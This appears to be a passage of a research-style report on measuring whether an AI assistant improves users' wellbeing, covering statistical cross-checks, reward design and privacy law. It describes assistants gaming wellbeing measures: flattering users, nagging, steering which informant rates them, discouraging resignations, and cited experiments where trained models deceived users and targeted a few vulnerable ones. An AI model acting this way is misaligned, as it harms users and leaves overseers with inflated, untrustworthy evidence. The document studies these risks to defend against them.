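A developer may have self-reports from 100,000 users per group but informant ratings for only 1,000. The self-reports give a precise average that may be inflated, while the informant ratings are harder to inflate but give a noisier average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for combining machine-learning predictions with a few careful measurements, and the same method can combine these two samples. It takes the average self-report in the large sample and adds the average difference between the two measures (informant rating minus self-report) in the small sample.

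Suppose self-reports rise by 0.20 in the large sample. Among the users with informants, self-reports rise by 0.24 and informants' ratings by 0.14. The correction is 0.14 − 0.24 = −0.10, and the corrected gain is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The large sample shows that the small sample's rise in self-reports was a little high by chance (0.24 rather than 0.20), so the informants' 0.14 is probably a little high as well.

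The method doesn't assume that self-reports are accurate. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, poor predictions don't make the estimate more precise, but they don't bias it. In the simple version of the method, they can make it less precise. With a correlation of 0.36 between self-reports and informant ratings, the corrected estimate has 28% more variance than the informants' ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting the weight given to self-reports. The best weight here is about 0.36, which makes the corrected gain 0.14 + 0.36 × (0.20 − 0.24), or about 0.13. The tuned estimate is essentially never worse than one that ignores self-reports.

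According to Chen and colleagues, adding a cheap measure to a careful one reduces the number of careful measurements needed by roughly the square of the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.36 saves 13%, which reduces 392 informants per group to about 341. A cheap measure that explained half the variance in informants' ratings would halve the number. If the developer analyzes changes in each user's ratings, the relevant correlation is between changes in the two measures. With correlations as weak as those typical of the daily ratings in Geneva and at Stanford, the saving would be only 2% to 8%.

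Prediction-powered inference also treats the careful measure as the truth. It can adjust 100,000 self-reports to match what informants would have said, but any error the informants share remains in the result. The small sample must be drawn at random from the large one, and the assistant must treat its members like everyone else. Money is therefore better spent on measuring the small sample well, with several informants and a mood diary for each user, than on enlarging the large one.

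### Audit, release condition or reward

A developer can use the cross-check just to audit the trained assistant, to decide whether to release the update to users, or as part of the reward that shapes the assistant's behavior during training.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why the last two differ so much. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI (one that does what its designers intend), and that a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains systems without using the test and then discards those that fail it, half of the rest will be aligned. If the developer trains systems to pass the test, and passing is easy to fake, nearly all will pass but only about 10% will be aligned.

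The two-source test gives somewhat better odds as a release condition. Suppose one in ten updates that raise self-reports by 0.20 brings a real gain, the other nine only inflate the self-reports, and the developer releases an update only if informants' ratings rise significantly. With 392 rated users per group, 80% of the updates with real gains and 2.5% of the others would pass. Out of 100 such updates, that is eight with real gains and about two without, so 78% of released updates would bring a real gain.

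Repeated attempts weaken the condition. A developer who tries 20 purely inflated updates has a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. According to the post, developers also don't pick ideas at random. They try something similar to whatever scored best before, which is a mild form of training on the test. Commenters added that ideas tend to succeed or fail together, in which case discarding one and trying the next may not help. A developer should at least set the number of attempts in advance and use new informants for each.

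A release condition also has no effect if the company overrides it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Within days, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The A/B test was unlikely to catch this because it relied on the same kind of approval that the reward had encouraged. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches when indirect measurements or testers' judgment raise concerns, even if A/B tests look good.

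A wellbeing test would take longer than that. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks, so a test that followed users for two months would take up most of the time between updates.

Adding informants' ratings to the reward alongside self-reports would make training favor real improvements more than it does now. With equal weights, a real gain that adds 0.20 to both sources would earn twice as much as inflation that adds 0.20 to self-reports alone. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, argues that some indirect measures are better used in training and others better held in reserve. But once informants' ratings earn a reward, a rise in them is no longer independent evidence, and the developer needs another source to check it. The remaining candidates are mostly behavioral markers, which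 require several times as many users to detect the same gain. The developer would therefore be giving up the most sensitive check available for a somewhat better reward.

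## How the cross-checks can themselves be gamed

Most of the evidence for informant ratings and behavioral markers comes from studies in which nobody gained much by changing them. A developer creates a reason to change these measures by rewarding an assistant for raising them, or by keeping only the versions of the assistant that score well.

Goodhart's law applies to informant reports and behavioral markers as much as to self-reports. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Donald Campbell made a similar point about schools in 1976. He and Fiske had earlier argued for validating measures by independent methods. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but would lose that value and distort the teaching once the scores became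 its goal.

### What incentive theory predicts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A higher bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, might drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the smaller the bonus should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even if the employer can measure part of the work accurately and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

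The model fits an assistant only loosely, because an assistant doesn't get tired. But a reply has limited room, and a reminder to walk takes space the assistant could have used to help with a debt. A developer's equivalent of paying a fixed wage is to leave wellbeing scores out of the reward.

A worker may also fake results. Holmström (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives a simple model in which measured output is

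x = e₁ + e₂

where e₁ is real work and e₂ is manipulation, which is worth nothing to the employer. Suppose a unit of real work is worth 1, real work costs the worker e₁²/2, and manipulation costs k × e₂²/2, so that a small k means cheating is easy. A worker paid a bonus of α per unit of x will choose e₁ = α and e₂ = α/k. The bonus that maximizes the value of the work minus both costs is k/(k + 1). If cheating is as hard as working (k = 1), the best bonus is 0.5, and half the measured output is fake. If k is 1/4, the best bonus is only 0.2, and 80% of the output is fake.

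Holmström notes that workers may dislike manipulation on moral grounds, which would make k larger in this model. A developer can't assume that a trained assistant will have a similar reluctance.

Wells Fargo, an American bank, pushed its branch managers hard to sell customers additional products. The business grew profitably for years. As the bank raised its sales goals, some managers began opening accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Training an assistant on wellbeing scores could go a similar way. Once the assistant has learned most of the useful advice it can give, tricks may be the easiest remaining way to raise the score.

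### How an assistant could influence each source

#### Informants

Informants rely partly on what the user tells them, so an assistant could change their ratings by influencing what he says. It might encourage him to call his sister after good days and to talk to the assistant after bad ones. His sister would then honestly report that he sounds happier, although he has as many bad days as before and no longer gets her sympathy when he has them.

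An assistant could raise informant ratings more quickly by influencing which informant the user chooses. A user who has to name an informant might ask the assistant for advice, and it could suggest a friend who always thinks the user is fine instead of a brother who worries. If different informants' ratings of the same person correlate .42, as in the Illinois study, always picking the most favorable of three would raise the average rating by about 0.64 standard deviations. Doing this for only one user in three would raise the average by about 0.21, as much as the real gain in the earlier examples.

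Informants may use the same assistant. A wife who receives a questionnaire about her husband could ask the assistant what to answer. A developer can train it to refuse such requests, but it could still spend months assuring her that his moods are normal.

#### Behavioral markers

An assistant can raise step counts by reminding people to walk. HeartSteps, a research app, uses reinforcement learning to decide when to suggest a walk, with a reward based on the steps recorded over the next half hour. The algorithm also accounts for how many suggestions a user has recently received, because people tire of frequent prompts. Rewarding steps makes sense for an app meant to get people walking, but an assistant meant to improve wellbeing could use the same method to raise this behavioral marker while annoying its users and leaving their wellbeing no better.

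Time in bed and the number of messages sent are just as easy to raise. In the experiment by Mousavi-Raad and colleagues, adolescents on a fixed schedule slept half an hour longer without a detectable improvement in mood. An assistant could increase the number of messages by suggesting that a lonely user send a quick greeting to ten acquaintances, even if none replied.

Some tricks raise the recorded number without changing the behavior. *Evaluating the Carrot Rewards App, a Population-Level Incentive-Based Intervention Promoting Step Counts* cites a test in which iPhones missed about 1,340 steps a day in everyday use, probably because people did not always carry them. Someone who starts carrying the phone everywhere could add over a thousand recorded steps a day without walking more. The assistant wouldn't have to ask for this, because a user who likes talking to it all day will keep the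 phone close.

A user can also make their activity record look better by wearing the device only on good days, and the usual methods for cleaning data may inflate the record further. *Impact of COVID-19 on Physical Activity Among 10,000 Steps Members*, a study of an Australian walking program, excluded 77,311 days with fewer than 1,000 steps on the assumption that people had not worn their trackers all day. That is reasonable for a walking program. But suppose a depressed man walks 8,000 steps on five days of the week and spends the other two in bed, taking 600 steps each day. The rule would raise his average from about 5,900 to 8,000.

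#### Quitting, moving and separating

An assistant rewarded when fewer users quit their jobs could talk users into staying. When a woman says she wants to resign, it might ask whether she has enough savings, mention the weak job market and suggest waiting until spring. A careful friend might say the same things, so a reader couldn't tell from one conversation whether the advice was honest.

Exits seem too rare and too slow to be useful in training, but a developer could solve this with the kind of outcome-predicting model that Anderson and colleagues suggest. If that model learned that people who talk about resigning often do resign, the assistant could earn a reward as soon as a user stopped talking about it.

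### Cheating by users

People also fake behavioral data for their own benefit. Discovery, a South African insurer, rewards exercise with coffee, smoothies and discounts through its Vitality program. Discovery's *Enjoying rewards you didn’t earn?* describes members who lay in bed waving an arm to reach 10,000 steps, or strapped their trackers to dogs or to children at a trampoline park. Fortune (2016), citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes people in office fitness contests who attached their trackers to hamster wheels, power tools and ceiling fans. A dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day.

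These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how many walkers were honest. Vitality's chief executive told htxt.africa in 2016 that he believed most members were honest but that the abuse of inaccurate data was higher than ever.

Vitality responded by asking for evidence that was harder to fake, mainly average heart rate during exercise, but this affected honest members too. The program stopped accepting Fitbit data because Fitbit supplied heart-rate zones instead of averages, and it dropped the cycling and running app Strava partly because users could enter their own workouts. The rules also changed twice within about three months, and some members complained that they had signed up for an Apple Watch on the old terms. In an article on TechCentral, a reporter found that the heart rate she needed for a run to count as vigorous would rise from 133 to 152 beats per minute.

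Software can learn to detect some of this cheating. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, paid 14 people $2 each time they fooled a phone app into recording walking while they sat, or sitting while they walked. Ten succeeded, mostly by shaking the phone or walking very smoothly. The researchers retrained the app on each successful trick and let the person try again, and within a few rounds nobody could fool it. Software trained only on 13 people's normal movements correctly classified the remaining person's deceptive movements about 47% of the time. Adding the 13 people's tricks to the training data raised this to about 84%.

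This is encouraging, but the 84% comes from recorded tricks, and people facing the improved software might have invented new ones. Companies can also investigate individual cases. According to *Put your money where your feet are*, StepBet, an app where people bet on reaching their own step goals, flags suspicious counts and may ask players for more data.

Users of an assistant have less reason to cheat on a wellbeing check, unless the developer pays them for good results or they fear losing a version they like. Random assignment also removes much of the damage. If 5% of users in each group put their trackers on dogs, both averages rise by about the same amount and the difference between them barely changes. Distortion by the assistant is more dangerous because it mainly affects the group with the new version, so it looks like a gain in wellbeing.

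Fraud detection doesn't help with that kind of distortion. A man who walks around the block six times because his assistant keeps nagging him has really taken the steps, so software trained to detect steps faked by shaking a phone should accept them.

A trial with 800 employees in Singapore illustrates how a real change in behavior can fail to bring the expected benefit. Three of the four groups received Fitbits, and two of these could also earn money by meeting step goals, one group for themselves and the other for charity. *The influence of a consumer-wearable activity tracker on sedentary time* explains that the researchers measured activity in all four groups with separate, sealed accelerometers. *Exercise in Obesity* reports that after six months, cash had raised moderate to vigorous activity by 29 minutes a week (95% interval 10 to 47). So the cash had increased people's actual activity,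 not just their Fitbit readings. But six months after the payments ended, none of the groups showed any improvement in weight or blood pressure.

### Rewarding two scores at once

An assistant rewarded on two sources could still game both. Suppose it can help, flatter, or nag users. Real help raises wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations, which adds 0.06 to self-reports (validity 0.6) and 0.025 to a behavioral marker (validity 0.25). Flattery adds 0.20 to self-reports, nagging adds 0.30 to the marker, and neither has any other effect.

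| Behavior | Gain in wellbeing | Self-report | Marker | Sum of the scores | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real help | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.025 | 0.085 | 0.025 |
| Flattery | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nagging | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Flattery and nagging | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the reward is the sum of the scores, nagging earns more than three times as much as real help. A developer could instead reward only the lower score, so a trick that raises only one score earns nothing. Real help then earns more than flattery or nagging alone, but combining them earns eight times as much as real help.

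An assistant that could combine flattery, nagging and real help would score highest, and its users would benefit somewhat. The outcome is worse if more of one behavior leaves less room in its replies for the others, as with the competing tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Suppose each behavior's gain is proportional to the effort spent on it. The reward is then highest when the assistant spends 60% of its effort on flattery and 40% on nagging, which raises each score by 0.12. Replacing any of this with real help would lower the reward.

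Dividing each score by its validity makes the comparison fairer, since real help then counts as 0.10 on both. But flattery counts as 0.33 on self-reports, and the assistant can match that on the marker by nagging users just enough to raise the marker by 0.083 before the division. Training would tend to stop there, because more nagging wouldn't raise the smaller score, which is the one rewarded. A rise of 0.20 in self-reports and 0.083 in the marker exactly fits the statistical test's pattern for a real improvement, so rewarding the smaller score could teach the assistant to pass the test.

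Adding informant reports to the reward would make gaming it harder, because the assistant would need a third trick. But it could look for one over as many conversations as training allowed.

### Models that learned to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) showed that a model can learn such tricks in training without anyone intending it. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and rate its replies. Over several rounds, they trained it to produce more of the replies these simulated users liked. It learned to encourage users tempted by drugs or theft to give in, and to tell travelers that failed bookings had gone through.

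The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from clues in their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while treating the others properly. This would be very hard to detect with tests based on averages. If an assistant inflated informants' ratings by a full standard deviation for 2% of users, the average would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 39,000 rated users per group.

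Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage people from booking, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" An assistant rewarded for fewer resignations or separations could likewise learn to discourage people from quitting or separating. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the harmful training. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

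The experiments show that a model can learn to exploit a few users who reward such behavior. They provide little evidence about how many real people would reward it, because the users were simulated and the researchers call one of their four scenarios unrealistic.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that training on user feedback can also cause problems outside simulations. OpenAI believes that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A developer who adds a behavioral marker to the reward should therefore check whether the existing rewards still control the behavior they controlled before.

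El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied misalignment in models that compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India instead of simulated users, in experiments with real stakes on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behavior. Similar measurements of a wellbeing assistant could reveal increasing flattery before it measurably affected anyone's ratings.

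### Evaluators that share errors

Adding informants or markers makes gaming harder only if the same trick doesn't work on all of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this idea with reward models, which are trained to predict which replies people will prefer. They combined the scores of five reward models and used the result to train a language model or to select among its replies. The combinations worked better than single reward models, especially when the five were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on general text). In one comparison, the selected summaries scored higher than ordinary ones on a larger reward model 90% of the time when the five had separate pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

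But training could still exploit preferences that all five shared. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Using the lowest of the five scores, much like rewarding the smaller score in the example above, generally worked less well than other ways of combining them.

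In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of models evaluated another model's answers to school math problems. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the group's scores kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that combining reward models removes independent errors but not shared ones.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much the extra evaluators are worth. If the errors of J evaluators correlate ρ with one another on average, they are as good as

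J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of .5, three informants are worth 1.5 independent informants, and even a hundred would be worth less than two.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. The same problem arises when every informant misses a user's private feelings. To detect such an error, a developer needs evidence from outside the group, such as a mood diary. But the diary has its own errors, which will look like an error shared by all the informants. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent, and recommend choosing two that work in different ways.

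### Defenses and their limits

#### Audit measures

An audit measure is one that a developer uses to inspect a trained system and never to reward it. The sealed accelerometers in Singapore were an audit measure, since the employees earned money for steps on their Fitbits. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an AI example in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset, then used one to train an assistant and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but they diverged as training moved the assistant further from its starting point.

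The gap between the two reward models may have been too small, because both were built on the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models missed some of the reward hacking that an unrelated judge picked up. Similarly, a developer who rewards an assistant for users' answers to one life-satisfaction question shouldn't rely on a longer life-satisfaction scale to audit it, because flattery would raise both scores. Informants' ratings would be a better choice, provided that the assistant isn't rewarded for raising them.

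#### Delayed and rotating checks

Delay is a common remedy for short-term manipulation in the workplace. Holmström argues that pay should depend on later information when that information is valuable, and thinks it was a mistake to let executives sell their stock options so quickly in the 1990s. The delayed follow-ups that Anderson and colleagues propose would work similarly, but, like randomly timed questions, they would be less effective against influence that builds up over months.

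Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-term training improve.

A developer could also rotate the markers so that the assistant can't tell which one will count. Suppose the reward uses one of four markers, chosen at random each month, and real help raises each of them by 0.025. Nagging about steps would then earn 0.30 / 4 = 0.075 on average, which is still three times as much as real help. The developer would need more than 12 such markers before real help earned more, and the assistant could nag about several at once. Rotation works better for audits, because the assistant isn't rewarded there for learning to cover every possibility. But frequent changes make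 it harder to compare one version of the assistant with the next.

#### Informants the user did not pick

The easiest way for users to influence who reports on them is to choose their most favorable informant. The developer can prevent this by asking each user for a list of contacts before they start using the assistant, then drawing names from it at random. Some of the people drawn will know the user less well, and their ratings are likely to be less accurate.

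Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to manipulate than users because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Informants are harder to manipulate than users but easier than paid raters. They don't have to take part in the user's conversations with the assistant, but the user may have told it a great deal about them. The assistant should at least have no information about which relatives or friends will receive a survey, or when. Even then, it could encourage the user to sound cheerful with everyone.

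#### Checking the conversations

Ratings and markers show only the result of the assistant's behavior, so it makes sense to check the conversations for flattery, nagging and pressure to keep talking. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a language model judge caught blatant encouragement of drug use but often missed subtler steering. The judge also needs to be given conversations like those in the assistant's training, since a model that manipulates 2% of users may pass a general test.

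A simpler defense is to put less weight on the wellbeing reward. Developers commonly penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point during training, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that this helps limit reward hacking. Like Holmström's smaller bonus, this defense also reduces the incentive for real improvement.

### How an audit becomes a target

Keeping a measure out of the training reward isn't enough to prevent gaming if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions. The highest audit score will tend to be too high, partly because of luck and partly because that version happens to influence informants.

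Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on this effect for a model that produces K replies and picks the one with the highest score. If the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of s and are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the winner's score will be too high on average by at most

s × √(2 ln K)

The same mathematics applies to choosing among K versions of an assistant. With 392 rated users per group, the informant-reported gain has a standard deviation of about 0.07 from chance alone. The table also shows the average overstatement if the errors are normal and independent and no version is really better than the others.

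| Versions compared | Average overstatement | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

A developer who compared 100 useless versions could expect the best one to show a gain of 0.18, nearly as large as the real gain of 0.20 the test was designed to detect.

Retesting the winning version with new informants removes only the part of the overstatement that is due to luck. Suppose the versions differ in how much they mislead informants, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best-looking of 20 would then overstate its benefit by about 0.19 even if the developer surveyed a million informants, and retesting wouldn't correct this because the version would mislead the new informants too.

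The problem grows when the developer builds each version on whatever scored best before, a habit described earlier as a mild form of training on the test. Afrin and Shihab show that their limit still holds for this kind of search, but only if the evaluators' errors stay as well behaved after each round as at the start. That is hard to guarantee when every round favors versions that informants overrate.

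The developer could reserve one source, such as mood diaries from a new group of users, for a single check just before release. If the version fails and the developer changes it, the next check will need a source that nobody has used to guide the changes.

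## Privacy and consent of users, relatives and friends

Most defenses against gaming require more data, such as a report from another informant, another behavioral marker, or a mood diary kept in reserve. Some of this data would reveal more about the user than the rating it is meant to check, and much of it would describe people who have never used the assistant.

### What each check collects

| Check | Who supplies the data | Whom it describes | What else it can reveal | Who could misuse it |
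|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informant's rating | Friend, relative or colleague | User and informant | A quarrel, an illness, the fact that the user has an assistant | Partner, opposing lawyer in a divorce |
| Sleep and heart rate | Wristband or ring | User | Pregnancy, infection, medication | Insurer, employer |
| Steps | Phone or wristband | User | Age, gender, education | Insurer, employer |
| Location | Phone | User and the people visited | Home, workplace, religion, sexual orientation | Data broker, stalker |
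| Calls, messages and sound | Phone or recorder | Everyone on the line or in the room | Friendships, affairs, other people's secrets | Partner, blackmailer |
| Quitting, moving, separating | User or public profiles | User, partner and children | Income, a new address | Creditor, former partner |

In *You Are How You Walk*, Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023) used step counts to infer people's gender, age and education, and to link records from the same person at different times. Location is even more sensitive. *INTACT* (2025) points out that the places where people regularly spend time reveal their home and workplace, and sometimes their sexual orientation, if they go to LGBT venues.

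Data can be misused without a security breach. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* warns that manufacturers are very likely to share or sell the data their devices collect. It cites a survey of 106 people with health apps or wearables, 53% of whom did not know how their device handled their information. Even a company that never sells data may be legally required to hand it over, so a sister's rating of her brother could appear in his custody case.

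### People who never agreed

A man can let a developer analyze his own sleep, but he can't consent for his sister, and many records of his social life include information about her. His call log may show that she rang him at two in the morning on four nights in March. Similarly, a record of a couple's separation is about both partners. In the GLOBEM project, students' phones logged nearby Bluetooth devices, which would have included those of roommates and strangers. The audio recorders that Sun and colleagues used could pick up anyone within earshot.

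Asking permission from everyone a user exchanges messages with isn't practical, because that may be a hundred people in a month. The developer can avoid most of the problem by not collecting identities. A phone could count how many different people its owner talked to this week, send only the count, and keep the names on the device. In a few cases, data without names would still describe someone else. If two people live together, a record of the nights one of them spent alone also shows when the other was away.

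A user's consent also has limits. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, note that research participants often struggle to understand the privacy terms they agree to. Even those who understand the terms have no control over the data once researchers have shared it.

### What asking an informant gives away

If an AI company sends a woman a questionnaire about how satisfied her brother is with his life, she learns that he uses the company's assistant. He may not want her to know that, especially if he talks to it about her.

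The timing of a questionnaire can also reveal that a user may be struggling. Suppose one user in ten is struggling, and the developer sends questionnaires to the informants of all these users but to the informants of only 5% of the others. An informant who knew this policy and received a questionnaire could infer a 69% chance that the user was struggling. If the developer chose users at random, receiving a questionnaire would reveal nothing about how the user was doing. The developer should therefore never send extra questionnaires about users it is worried about, even though it would most like to ask about them.

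#### Trusted Contact

ChatGPT has a feature that contacts a user's friend or relative about safety concerns, rather than to check self-reported wellbeing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) explains that an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but includes no transcript.

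ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature shows what involving a second person requires, though it can't serve as a cross-check because it only sends the contact a warning and doesn't collect a rating of the user. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the invitation includes the user's name and email address. OpenAI also receives the contact's details from the user before the contact has agreed to anything. The contact can decline the invitation or leave later.

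Few people may know about the feature. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reports that ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about it. A colleague who set up a new account wasn't told either, and when she asked the chatbot in voice mode, it at first denied having such a feature. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures.

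#### A controlling partner

Suppose a woman's husband reads her messages and decides whom she sees. He would expect to be her informant, and she may not feel able to refuse. His rating would be unreliable, because he might report that she is perfectly happy, or that she has become unstable since she started using the assistant. One unreliable rating hardly changes an average over hundreds of users, so the greater danger is to her. He could learn from the questionnaire that she confides in an assistant, and from her location record, if he got hold of it, that she visited a lawyer or a shelter.

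The usual safeguards work badly when a user's husband monitors her. Drawing informants at random from her list of contacts doesn't help if he watches her write it, and asking her privately whether it is safe to contact him is dangerous if he reads her phone. The developer could send him a questionnaire and discard his answers, which might spare her an argument, but this would deceive him and still reveal that she uses the assistant.

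It would be safer to let every user leave out anyone, or decline altogether, without giving a reason and without leaving a visible trace in the app. The developer should also not collect exact locations. Many users in her position would then be missing from the test, so it would provide little evidence about whether the assistant was helping them or persuading them to put up with their situation. This gap is serious, but the developer shouldn't put these users at risk to close it.

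### Health data in ChatGPT

OpenAI already receives some of the behavioral data that a cross-check would use. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users in the United States have been able since July 23 to connect medical records and Apple Health, which can include sleep and activity data. ChatGPT can then use the data in its answers. Android users can now connect similar data.

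OpenAI does not train its foundation models on the synced data. At launch it also promised not to train them on conversations that used the data, regardless of the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, now says that the company may use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from the data, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* tells users who object to turn off the setting "Improve the model for everyone".

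This change would matter to a developer who wanted to use sleep as an audit measure. If a user asks why he is tired and the assistant replies that he slept five hours a night last week, the figure becomes part of the conversation. To keep it out of training, the developer would have to exclude that conversation as well as the synced record. An assistant that can read the sleep data could also learn which advice changes it.

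The notice lists answering questions, customer support, security and legal duties among the uses of the data, but it does not list checking what users say about their wellbeing. The notice also covers what users enter about their family's health. A woman who mentions her father's alcoholism discloses his condition without his consent.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about anyone who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Data about physical or mental health has extra protection, and a developer would usually need the person's explicit consent to use it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, so a low life-satisfaction rating combined with weeks of broken sleep would probably count as health data, though a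 rating of 7 by itself might not.

The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as keeping friends' numbers in a phone, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that copies the call log. The GDPR also gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them, so a user could ask for his sister's rating of him. The developer may withhold data to protect other people's rights, but it shouldn't promise the sister that her rating will always stay secret. Informants who expect the user to see their answers may be less honest.

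The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or pulse. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned this in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer could not use wristbands to check whether an office assistant was making staff happier. Elsewhere, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, begin on December 2, 2027. These rules cover a model that estimates sadness from a user's pulse, but not a friend's questionnaire. Sleep totals are harder to classify, and so is life satisfaction, because it is more a judgment than an emotion.

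HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. OpenAI says Health in ChatGPT is not intended for use by such organizations. State laws fill part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act and a similar law in Nevada have applied to most companies since March 31, 2024. Both require consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs. Few users request an audit of their own answers, so a developer would probably need separate consent to run one. Washington's law also covers health information a company infers from other data, and it lets people sue.

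### How easily records lead back to a person

Removing names from location data does little to hide whose it is. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. One time and place from a person's record was enough to identify that record in about 13% of cases, and two were enough in about 97%.

Naming a record's owner is a further step after singling out the record, and it used to take a skilled analyst. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, used AI agents for this step. They simulated three weeks of location data around the real homes and workplaces of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. The agents worked out the two addresses and searched public registers, company websites and social media for a matching person. The agents named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. On average, each attempt cost $2.24 and took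 17 minutes. In 2007, a researcher using real GPS data and a telephone directory named about 5% of 172 drivers.

The sample was small, and about half the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, which makes them easier to name. The agents also relied on Swiss registers that have no equivalent in some countries. But real data would include evenings at a sports club or a church, which could help identify people. At $2.24 per person, trying to name all 1,000 members of a panel would cost $2,240.

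Motion data can identify people even without location data. Nebeker and colleagues describe a study that re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw wrist motion data. An attacker would still need another recording labeled with the person's name, such as one from an employer's fitness program.

Totals are much safer than raw data. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a model on people's Monday to Wednesday activity records from an American health survey, then tested whether it could recognize the same people from their Thursday and Friday records. The table shows how many of 4,720 adults it matched, with and without six demographic facts (age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth).

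| Information used | Activity in 20-minute totals | Activity in daily totals |
|---|---|---|
| Activity alone | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Activity and demographics | 94.9% | 87.0% |

Demographics alone matched 81%, which is most of the 95% figure. For a developer who compares daily steps, storing exact ages and incomes beside them is therefore a bigger privacy concern than the steps themselves.

### Protections and what they cost

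#### Computing on the device

A phone can turn raw motion data into a daily step count and send only the count. It can also discard the most revealing features before sending anything. *From Coordinates to Context* (2025), a study of detecting stress with phones, removed features that record how regularly someone returns to the same places, because these make people easier to recognize.

The developer then can't go back to the raw data. If a software update changes how the phone counts steps, nobody can recalculate the old figures. Detecting a user who shakes the phone to fake a walk also requires raw motion data, so the detection software would have to run on the phone.

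#### Group averages

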